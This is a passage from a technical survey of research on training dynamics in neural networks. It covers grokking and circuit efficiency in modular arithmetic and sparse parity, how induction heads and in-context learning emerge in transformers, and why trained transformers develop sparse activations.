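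The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every neuron with that frequency, so spreading the phases cannot remove it. He et al. prove that, with all frequencies equally represented, it leaves false peaks at $2x$ and $2y$. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, gets 10.5 units, the false peaks at 10 and 18 get 4.75 each, and all other answers get −1. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights can widen its lead as much as needed.

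They also built networks by hand with 128 neurons each. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, about 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. Diversity is therefore useful, but that alone does not explain how it arises. While the weights are small, each neuron's updates do not depend on the other neurons. The phases are spread out at the end of training because they were random at the start. He and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, alignment preserves an even spread of incoming phases. In this case, the division of labour comes from the random starting weights, and gradient descent amplifies it.

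### What is proved and what is observed

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| All frequencies with balanced phases give the right answer | Proof for squaring neurons |
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it, and its phases align | Proof for squaring neurons with small weights, early in training |
| The best-aligned frequency wins | Proof, with high probability, for squaring neurons whose frequencies start at equal size |
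| A larger starting wave also helps | The approximate equations and simulations |
| ReLU neurons end with one frequency | Observation; a proof covers single updates |
| Grokking has three stages | Observation |

The proof for ReLU neurons shows that an update to a single-frequency neuron also has components at multiples of that frequency, which shrink roughly with the square of the multiple. The proof does not cover a whole training run.

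The best-supported proofs cover networks with squaring activations, which work less well in practice than ReLU. He and colleagues report that squaring neurons often train unstably, because the few that align first grow so fast that they dominate the output. ReLU networks learned the full pattern consistently. The proofs also assume training on the full dataset with plain gradient flow, so they do not cover AdamW, weight decay or grokking.

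### Grokking as refinement

To produce grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs for testing and added weight decay. In the first stage, up to about step 2,200, the network fitted the training pairs. It also got about 70% of the test pairs right, because swapping the two numbers, as in (5, 9) and (9, 5), never changes its output, and most test pairs had their mirror image in the training set. It failed completely on the test pairs whose mirror image was not in the training set.

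The network memorised the training set in two steps. By step 1,000 it had learned the pairs that appeared in both orders, but its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero. It learned those pairs later.

In the second stage, the test loss fell sharply. The weights were still growing overall, but each neuron's weaker frequencies shrank. After about step 10,000, the training loss was almost zero, the weights began to shrink, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%. He and colleagues attribute the pruning in both later stages to weight decay. They infer this from changes in the weights' size and sparsity over time, which is weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues' runs with different amounts of weight decay.

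The weights also shrink at different times in the two experiments. The squared weights were already falling while the transformer's circuit formed, but in He and colleagues' network they grew until the last stage. In that network, each neuron already had a dominant frequency emerging by the end of memorisation, along with noise at other frequencies. The memorising solution there is closer to a noisy version of the general one than to a separate circuit that the general one later replaces.

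### A few neurons take over from a thousand

Replacement better describes what Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla observed on a different task, sparse parity, in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023). Each input is a string of 40 values, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. Merrill and colleagues trained a network with a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples, using SGD with weight decay.

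To measure sparsity, the researchers removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and found the smallest number that could remain without changing any prediction. This number fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

These few neurons had weights about as large as the others' until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew rapidly. The weights of the neurons that had dominated during memorisation shrank towards zero. The final subnetwork could not reproduce the full network's predictions before the jump, but matched them afterwards. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay, and with four relevant values instead of three.

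Three values of +1 or −1 have eight combinations, so eight neurons can solve the task by detecting one combination each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six neurons, and suspect that their networks learned variants of these two. Training led to a very sparse network, but none of the runs found a solution with four neurons, although one exists.

Unlike the wave circuits, this circuit is sparse in the neurons themselves, which suggests that the task strongly influences the form sparsity takes. Merrill and colleagues believe that the rapid growth of a few neurons causes the jump in accuracy. Their evidence for this is only the timing, because they did not block the growth to see whether the jump would still happen.

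### The cost of memorising

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest why weight decay would favour a general circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it can produce large logits with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store something for each training example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so the weights it needs should stay the same size.

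Suppose that, to give right answers a certain lead over wrong ones, a memorising circuit needs squared weights of 0.1 per training example, while a general circuit always needs 100:

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 100 |

With 3,000 examples, switching from the memorising circuit to the general one reduces squared weight by 200 units without making the training answers any worse. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss plus the weight decay penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. With 500 examples it would do the opposite. The critical dataset size is the point where both circuits need the same squared weight, here 1,000 examples. Stronger weight decay multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor, so it should not change the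 critical size.

A delay also requires the general circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit. The strength of each table was a product of two trained numbers, as in the diagonal network, so a small starting value made it grow slowly. The simulation showed grokking when the general table grew more slowly but needed a smaller parameter norm to produce the same logits. When the general table instead needed a larger norm than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, there was no delay. The simulation confirms that the argument is consistent, but both circuits were built into it.

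They then tested the argument on one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113. To study memorisation alone, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits on larger datasets. In networks that relied almost entirely on waves, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the size of the dataset. Both results match the prediction, provided that networks memorise real sums in the same way as random labels.

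The theory also predicts that a network can lose what it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all pairs until they were perfectly accurate, then continued training them on only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed to nearly zero, even though every example in the subset was consistent with the general rule. They call this ungrokking. As predicted, the collapse was sharp and happened at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also appeared in other modular and symmetry-group tasks, and in most of these the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

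Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output and produce intermediate test accuracy. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83%. Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for a long time and then improved, including one that remained near 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%. Varma and colleagues think many of the six would also have generalised fully with more training, so these runs are weak evidence that the two circuits can coexist stably.

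Their results also show that the critical dataset size depends on where training starts. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned the general circuit kept that accuracy when retrained on 800 to 1,000. If relative efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting weights and the course of training affect which version of each circuit the network finds, and that some versions are more efficient than others. Why general circuits take longer to learn remains unexplained.

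### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency argument is that Power and colleagues, and later Thilak and colleagues (2022), observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest, without having tested it, that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, which would fit the finding that grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker.

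Thilak and colleagues link these cases to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that may act as a regulariser. Most of Varma and colleagues' runs grokked without such spikes, so slingshots are not necessary for grokking in general. Kumar and colleagues (2024), among others, describe grokking as a move from the lazy regime, in which the weights barely change, to the rich regime. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) obtained grokking on modular arithmetic in models that do not use backpropagation.

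Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation that does not depend on weight decay. The gradient reinforces a circuit that memorises one example only when that example comes up, and updates for other examples can damage it. A general circuit is reinforced by every example it answers correctly, so over time it should replace the memorising circuits. In this account, weight decay only speeds up the loss of the narrow circuits. Pope expected the narrow circuits to merge step by step into more general ones.

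In the comments, Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the efficiency paper, agreed that gradual merging is probably how most networks learn. But he argued that merging would give smooth learning curves, and that grokking occurs where there is no intermediate solution between memorising and the true rule. Pope and another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried raising the learning rate after memorisation to see whether the switch would speed up, and got inconsistent results.

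Ungrokking is hard to explain by how often training examples reinforce a circuit. When the dataset is made smaller, the general circuit still answers every remaining example correctly, so it should be reinforced at least as often as any memorising circuit, yet a memorising circuit replaces it. The efficiency argument predicted this result in advance. It is the better-supported explanation for networks trained with weight decay, but there is no comparable test for networks trained without weight decay.

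### Clustering heads

Networks do not always solve modular addition with waves. In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) studied sparse modular addition, in which the network sees 8 or 12 numbers and has to add only the first five, modulo 2 or 4. The network is a one-layer transformer whose attention has to learn which positions matter.

Early in training, some updates increased attention to irrelevant positions, presumably because this helped the model memorise particular batches. Later batches reversed those increases, while attention to the first five positions grew more consistently and became dominant. Odonnat and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent generally prunes connections in this way, keeping those that help on all the data. Under this hypothesis, conflicting updates cause the pruning, and weight decay isn't needed.

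For addition modulo 2, the attention layer ended up focusing on the zeros among the first five numbers. Its output fell into six clusters, one for each number of ones from zero to five. The next layer labelled each cluster as odd or even, which gives the sum modulo 2. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the term "clustering heads" for attention circuits that work on this task, and reports that they emerge in two stages during training. It also observes spikes in the loss, which it attributes to the high curvature of the normalisation layers.

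Earlier training on an easier task can affect whether the clusters form. In a version with two-dimensional vectors, Odonnat and colleagues trained a network first on addition modulo 2 and then on addition modulo 4. It developed 16 clusters, one for each sum from 0 to 15. A network of the same architecture and size did not develop this structure when trained only on addition modulo 4.

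## Experiments on how induction heads form

The wave circuits in the previous section do one kind of arithmetic. An induction head is useful on almost any text, but it depends on another head in an earlier layer. This makes it a good case for studying how training builds a circuit whose parts are of little use on their own.

### Two heads on a five-token sequence

In the sequence "red 7 blue 4 red", the pattern suggests that 7 comes next. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

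| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | 7 | blue | 4 | red |
| Preceding token, copied by the first head | none | red | 7 | blue | 4 |

The induction head, in the second layer, now attends from position 5. Its query represents "red", and its keys represent the tokens in the bottom row, so position 2 matches best. The head copies the value at position 2, the token 7, to the output, which raises the score of 7. The rule does not depend on the particular tokens, so it can also complete pairs that never appeared in training.

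A single ordinary head cannot do this because it compares only the information at two positions. Without the first head, position 2 contains no information about the "red" before it.

### The change in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in-context learning in 34 transformers over the course of training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). In-context learning is the ability to use earlier parts of the input to make better predictions without changing any weights. The researchers measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

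In models with at least two layers, this gap was below 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training, regardless of model size. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump, but none of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

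Timing alone cannot show that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position $j$ was a mixture of two ordinary keys,

$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training chose $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The key at position 2 can then include "red" directly, with no need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that, in the ordinary models, the sudden improvement had to wait for information about the preceding token.

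In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues could not run this test on their largest models and call the evidence there correlational. Later work suggests a narrower role for induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that a different group of heads learns tasks from a few examples in context.

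### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the sudden change on a much smaller task. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image from the same class as one of them. The network had to give the query's label. The images were handwritten characters from 50 classes, with one image per class. Each sequence paired its images with labels drawn at random from a set of five, so memorising a character's label did not help. The network had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs.

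At first the network learned only to split its prediction between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. The loss stayed flat for a while, then dropped suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also handled characters and pairs of labels that it had not seen in training.

To find the cause of the drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed chosen activations at the values a perfect circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn. For example, they forced a second-layer head to attend only to the correct label, and the network still had to learn to copy it.

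They divided the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
2. It copies the token there into the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors (routing).
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

Based on the effects of clamping different combinations, the steps were grouped into three subcircuits: previous-token (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 and the routing of queries and keys) and copying (step 5 and the routing of values).

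| Supplied by clamping | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three subcircuits | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 only | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| Previous-token subcircuit | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
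| Previous-token and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

The plateau and sudden drop appeared when at least two subcircuits had to develop together, and largely disappeared when only one did. The main pattern held for five sets of random starting weights. These runs used only one second-layer head. None of them left the previous-token subcircuit to develop alone, so there is only indirect evidence that it would learn smoothly. Supplying this subcircuit also made the task slightly easier, because the clamp kept the copied token separate from the original one.

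Checkpoints from an ordinary training run would have hidden this distinction. Singh and colleagues tracked copying with a progress measure similar in spirit to those Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, and copying also seemed to emerge suddenly. At each checkpoint, the measure tests copying with the other parts of the circuit made perfect, but the network had still learned copying while those parts were poor.

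Changing the training data showed that either matching or copying can delay the sudden drop in loss, although earlier explanations of induction heads had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy. Adding more classes of character made matching slower to learn but didn't slow copying. Adding more labels made copying much slower to learn, without a similar effect on matching. Both changes generally delayed the drop in the full network's loss.

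### Several heads doing the same job

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads. Because they were redundant, removing any one of them had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The network still got 98% right with only Head 3 left on, and did about as well with only the other seven.

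The induction heads' contributions add together. The first layer had three previous-token heads, which fed the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern.

The network needs only one second-layer head to learn the task. Singh and colleagues trained it eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head switched on. Every head learned the task alone, but later than the full network did. Extra heads speed up learning, and the starting weights help determine which head becomes strongest. Head 3 learned fastest alone and emerged first in the full network. The order of the others was less predictable. The second head to emerge was the third slowest when trained alone.

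Singh and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether later heads specialise in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, and two weaker heads copied those labels almost perfectly. But the sequences that Head 3 got wrong were mostly harder for the other heads too.

### Why the parts hold each other back

The plateau comes from a credit-assignment problem. Better matching lowers the loss only if the previous-token head has supplied something to match and the copying step passes the result to the output. Until then, the gradient provides little signal for improving matching. The previous-token head and the copying step likewise get little signal until the other parts work.

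A product of three numbers shows the effect. Suppose $abc$ has to equal 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc,$$

and similarly for $b$ and $c$. If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ were already 1, it would grow at 0.9, which is 90 times as fast.

| Factors that start at 0.1 (the rest fixed at 1) | Time until the product is 0.1 | Time until it is 0.9 |
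|---|---|---|
| Three | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Two | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| One | 0 | 2.2 |

With three factors, the product stays below 0.1 for four-fifths of this time, then rises to 0.9 in the last fifth. It is still about 0.008 halfway through. As in the diagonal network, starting from a smaller value lengthens the delay far more with three factors than with two.

Singh and colleagues used a version with three vectors and proved that the point where all three are zero is a saddle. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ from this point, the loss falls by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ for two vectors, so the network takes longer to leave the saddle. The model reproduces the shape of the clamped loss curves. It illustrates the explanation but was not derived from the transformer's equations.

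Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived a similar result for a simplified attention layer. "Sparse attention" here means that attention concentrates on a few tokens. Each input has $T$ tokens of $d$ random numbers, and the target is a fixed linear transformation of the last token. The layer has to learn both where to attend and which transformation to apply. Let $w$ measure how much of the transformation it has learned, and let $\Delta$ be the last token's lead in attention score. Both start at zero, and early in training

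$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+\Delta}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}.$$

Attention receives no learning signal while $w$ is zero, because shifting attention cannot improve an output that does not yet use the tokens. The transformation receives a weak signal from the start, because attention is spread evenly over $T$ tokens. Once $w$ has grown a little, attention and the transformation speed up each other's learning. In simulations, doubling $T$ or quadrupling $d$ roughly doubled the length of the plateau.

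Standard two-layer transformers also showed a plateau and a sudden drop, though the plateau's length depended on $T$ and $d$ in different proportions. Zucchet and colleagues then tested a recall task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. The network receives a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to return that key's value. The plateau's length grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. They suspect the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to form together. The patterns did form at the same time, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

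### Which data produce induction heads

In language-model training, the moment when induction heads appear is fairly predictable. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of weight updates before they emerge,

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length cuts the number of updates to about 1,800 but raises the number of tokens to 60 million. The fit was close for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size as a variable did not significantly improve it. Aoyama and colleagues trained only models of up to 350 million parameters and used saved checkpoints for the larger ones.

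Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text based on the statistics of real word pairs. They varied how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs (frequency) and how often the same second token follows it when it does (reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values reversed. Both texts repeat whole pairs equally often, but when reliability is low, copying the earlier continuation usually gives the wrong answer.

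In earlier image-classification experiments, summarised by Aoyama and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that burstiness, where examples of the same class appear close together, favoured in-context learning. Variation within classes and changing class membership also favoured it, but made the network less likely to memorise labels. The network learned in context and memorised labels well only when a few classes were common and many were rare. This may be because common classes are worth memorising, while the network has to rely more on context for rare ones. In the language experiments, a similarly uneven distribution of tokens mattered only when repetition was barely sufficient for induction heads to form.

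Repetition can also shorten the plateau. In the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, repeating the relevant key within the input made recall emerge up to four times as fast, and overrepresenting two keys across the training data made it emerge up to twice as fast. With too much repetition, models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that failed on unrepeated data. Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition in natural text while keeping batch size and sequence length fixed. More repetition gave stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they began to form.

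The two groups' results also seem to conflict on sequence length. Longer inputs delayed the ability in the recall task but reduced the number of updates needed in language models. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer natural texts supply more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and that this outweighs the added difficulty of searching a longer input. In the recall task, that difficulty has the larger effect.

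### Why in-context learning can fade

Further training can replace in-context learning with another strategy. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) modified the character task so that each class kept the same label throughout training. The task had 12,800 classes with 20 images each, and every sequence still contained a labelled example of the query's class. The network could therefore read the label from the context or memorise it.

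To test whether the network was using in-context learning or memorised labels, the researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences. If classes X and Y always had labels 24 and 25 in training, a test sequence might pair X with 25 and Y with 24. For a query from X, in-context learning gives 25 and memorisation gives 24. The network first followed the context and later switched to the memorised labels. Even then, it still used the context, picking out the memorised label from those in the sequence, and it did little better than chance if that label was absent.

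This hybrid strategy reuses the second layer of the induction circuit. During the switch, the first-layer heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead, while the second layer hardly changes. When Singh and colleagues inserted the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, including those from the in-context phase, the networks behaved almost as they had before.

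The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it second-layer and output weights from a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. That network had itself gone through an in-context phase, which might have been the only reason its weights helped, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network whose data allowed only the hybrid strategy. Weights saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. The two strategies share the second layer but compete for the first, and a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy did not develop in-context learning even when its data later allowed it.

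Singh and colleagues reasoned that the hybrid strategy eventually dominates because a memorised label is fixed, whereas in-context matching requires matching two different images of the same character. They tested this by using the same image in the context and as the query. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training in the small network and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers, although even the unmodified 12-layer runs were too short for it to disappear completely. In the language models of Olsson and colleagues, the in-context gap stayed constant after the early jump, so in-context learning may not fade on ordinary text as it does in a task with fixed labels.

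## Measurements of how few neurons fire in trained transformers

Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers. If these layers use ReLU, researchers can measure activation sparsity by counting how many activations are zero. Li, You and colleagues at Google (2023) did this for several kinds of transformer in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, then investigated what causes the zeros.

### T5 before and after training

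The main example was T5-Base, a language model that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. It has 24 MLPs with 3,072 ReLU neurons each. At the start of training, about 50% of the activations were nonzero, because random weights produce positive and negative weighted sums about equally often. By the end, the average was 2.7%, or roughly 83 neurons per MLP for each token, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. Most of the drop happened early in training, and the loss had no term that penalised activity.

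The 2.7% average reflects different neurons firing for different tokens, rather than a few neurons that always fire and many that never do. Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron fired on 409,600 token positions. In the first layer of the encoder (the half of T5 that reads the input), a few neurons fired about half the time, but about 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of positions. No neuron was dead, since even the least active one fired on about 0.001% of positions, or roughly four times. Other layers looked similar.

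Other transformers also became sparse. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, 6.3% of activations were nonzero, and in BERT fewer than 10% were. The image classifier ResNet was denser, with more than 10% nonzero in every layer. When BERT's neurons used tanh, a function that outputs zero only when its input is zero, the model showed no sparsity and was less accurate.

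Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had less than 1% nonzero activations, which no layer of the shallower versions reached. Widening the MLPs also lowered the percentage, but it increased the number of neurons active per token.

### Training on random data

The first of the five candidate causes is the data, which could explain the sparsity in several ways. Li and colleagues tested three of these ways by training ViT on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs.

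| Training data | Nonzero activations at the end | Compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | Under 10% in every layer | First five layers sparser, last seven denser |
| Images of random pixels | Under 10% in every layer | First four layers sparser, last few denser |
| Endless new random images with random labels | About 10–20% in layers five to eight | First four layers sparser, middle layers much denser |

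The first test shows that sparsity does not require labels that describe the images. Activations became even sparser when 50% or 70% of the labels were random. The second shows that sparsity does not require natural images, which vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. The third tests whether sparsity depends on spare capacity, since a large network can memorise a fixed random dataset and might need only a few neurons per example to do so. In this test the network never saw the same image-label pair twice, so it could not memorise the data. The share of active neurons still fell well below its initial 50%, so sparsity does not require the network to fit its training data.

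The data still matters, since every alteration changed the amount of sparsity and its distribution across layers. In the third test, the labels have nothing to do with the images, so the best prediction is the same for every image, and a neuron that responds to the image can only make the output worse. Keeping neurons inactive is therefore a good solution in that test, but it may not be on real data.

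Simpler experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this reading. In two-layer networks trained on endless random data, almost no neurons fired. On a fixed random dataset, activations were densest at about the minimum width needed to fit the data, and sparser in narrower and wider networks. Networks that cannot fit the data may therefore become sparse for different reasons than networks with spare capacity.

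### The push at the first step

Li and colleagues suggest that the dynamics of training cause the sparsity, and they prove a result about the first step. Take a network whose last hidden layer has weighted sums $p_j$ and activations $a_j = \max(0, p_j)$. Neuron $j$ has a vector of outgoing weights $v_j$, so the output is $f = \sum_j a_j v_j$. With target $y$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f-y\|^2$, the gradient for an active neuron $i$ is

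$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = (f-y)\cdot v_i = a_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(v_j\cdot v_i) - y\cdot v_i .$$

Before training, the outgoing weights are random, with a mean of zero and no correlation between neurons. The sum over other neurons therefore averages to zero. So does the last term, because the weights have no relation to the target yet. Only the first term is left:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2 > 0 .$$

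An untrained neuron adds something random to the output, so reducing its contribution reduces the error. On average, gradient descent therefore lowers the weighted sum of every active neuron. A silent neuron gets no gradient, so gradient descent does not raise its sum to compensate. Li and colleagues prove that the average gradient is also positive for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

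The push is proportional to the activation, so it is weak on inputs where the neuron barely fires. Pushes from other inputs can still silence the neuron on those inputs, because it uses the same weights and bias on all inputs. Suppose a neuron has weighted sums of 4, 1.9 and 0.1 on three inputs, the mean squared length of its outgoing weights is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The average push is 2, so if only the bias changes, it falls by 0.2. The weighted sums become 3.8, 1.7 and −0.1, and the neuron no longer fires on the third input.

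The theorem holds only at the start of training. After one step, the outgoing weights depend on the targets and the last term no longer averages to zero, so training can make useful neurons more active. Even at the first step, the result is an average over random weights, and a neuron whose outgoing weights happen to point towards the target may become more active. The proof also covers only the layer just before the output. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the early fall in T5, but it cannot explain why the percentage stays low or why it settles near 3%.

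### Flat minima

Gradient noise and large step sizes could keep pushing networks towards sparsity after the first step, as the theory for diagonal networks suggests. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, extend this idea to deep networks. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and the noise in SGD tends to drive networks out of sharp minima. Small changes to the incoming weights of a silent neuron usually have no effect, so silencing neurons is one way to make the loss flatter. An earlier paper, *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), calls sparsity a necessary step towards resistance to small changes in weights and hidden features.

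The formula in the newer paper is easiest to derive for a layer that processes one token. Let $x$ be the layer's input and $g_j$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron $j$. By the rule for a single neuron, the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is $g_j x$ if it is active and zero if it is silent. Adding up the squared gradients gives one term of $\|x\|^2 g_j^2$ for each active neuron, so on average

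$$\text{number of active neurons} = \frac{\text{sum of squared gradients}}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2 g_j^2 \text{ over active neurons}} .$$

With cross-entropy loss, the numerator equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves. For transformers, where all tokens share weights, Peng and colleagues calculate this measure for an equivalent network with a separate copy of the MLP weights for each token.

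They tracked both quantities while training ViT with ReLU on two image datasets. The curvature measure rose during training, indicating sharper layers, but the denominator rose faster, so the layers also became sparser. For example, if the numerator rises from 4 to 6 and the denominator from 0.04 to 0.3, the number of active neurons falls from 100 to 20. Late in training on ImageNet-1K, activations became denser again, perhaps because the scaling in the normalisation layers shrank the MLPs' inputs.

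Unlike the theorem about the first step, the formula applies to every layer and every training step. But it holds for any ReLU network, sparse or dense, because it only rewrites the gradient. Explaining sparsity also requires a reason why the denominator grows so fast, which the theory does not derive. Experiments that change the training procedure support a link with flatness more directly. Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations become sparser when the optimiser is designed to find flat minima or when the experimenter adds noise to the training examples.

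Another of their experiments separates zero activation from zero slope, which coincide in a ReLU network. They trained ViT with activation functions whose flat section outputs 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. For a typical input, at least 70% of the neurons in most of the deeper MLPs ended up on the flat section, where small changes to their inputs do not affect their output. Training seems to have favoured a zero slope rather than a zero activation, which fits the flatness argument better than the idea that training simply shrinks activations. The runs also included a modification meant to strengthen the effect, so they do not show how strong it is in ordinary training.

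### Keeping only the strongest activations

If sparse activations make a network less sensitive to disturbances, forcing a network to be sparser should make it more robust. Li and colleagues built a "Top-k" transformer, which keeps the $k$ largest activations in each MLP and sets the rest to zero, both during training and afterwards. They compared an ordinary ViT with a version that kept 128 of 3,072 activations, without adjusting any other settings:

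| Test on ImageNet-1k | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise in the images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
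| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error is the gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. When 80% of the labels were random, the ordinary network began to lose accuracy on new images after about 45,000 steps, while the Top-128 network kept improving.

An L1 penalty on the activations had similar benefits, so they don't depend on the Top-k rule. At a moderate strength, the penalty lowered the share of nonzero activations from 5.67% to 4.52% and raised accuracy under Gaussian noise to 42.78%, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. A penalty 100 times as strong lowered the share to 1.60%, but accuracy on normal images fell to 73.21%. These experiments show that some extra sparsity can make ViT more robust, but not that ordinary training produces sparsity for that reason.

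### Activations that are almost never exactly zero

Most current language models use an activation function other than ReLU. Many use SiLU, which turns an input $z$ into $z/(1+e^{-z})$. An input of −5 gives about −0.03, which is small but not zero. The MLPs are usually also gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies SiLU or a similar function to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other. Counting zeros would show hardly any sparsity, so researchers set small activations to zero and measure how many they can remove before the model gets noticeably worse.

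In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) ignore the neurons that add least to an MLP's output and count the rest as active. They set each layer's cut-off so that the relative error in the MLP's output is the same in every layer, and raise this error until perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) is 1% higher. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this gave 61% fewer active neurons than counting nonzero activations, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

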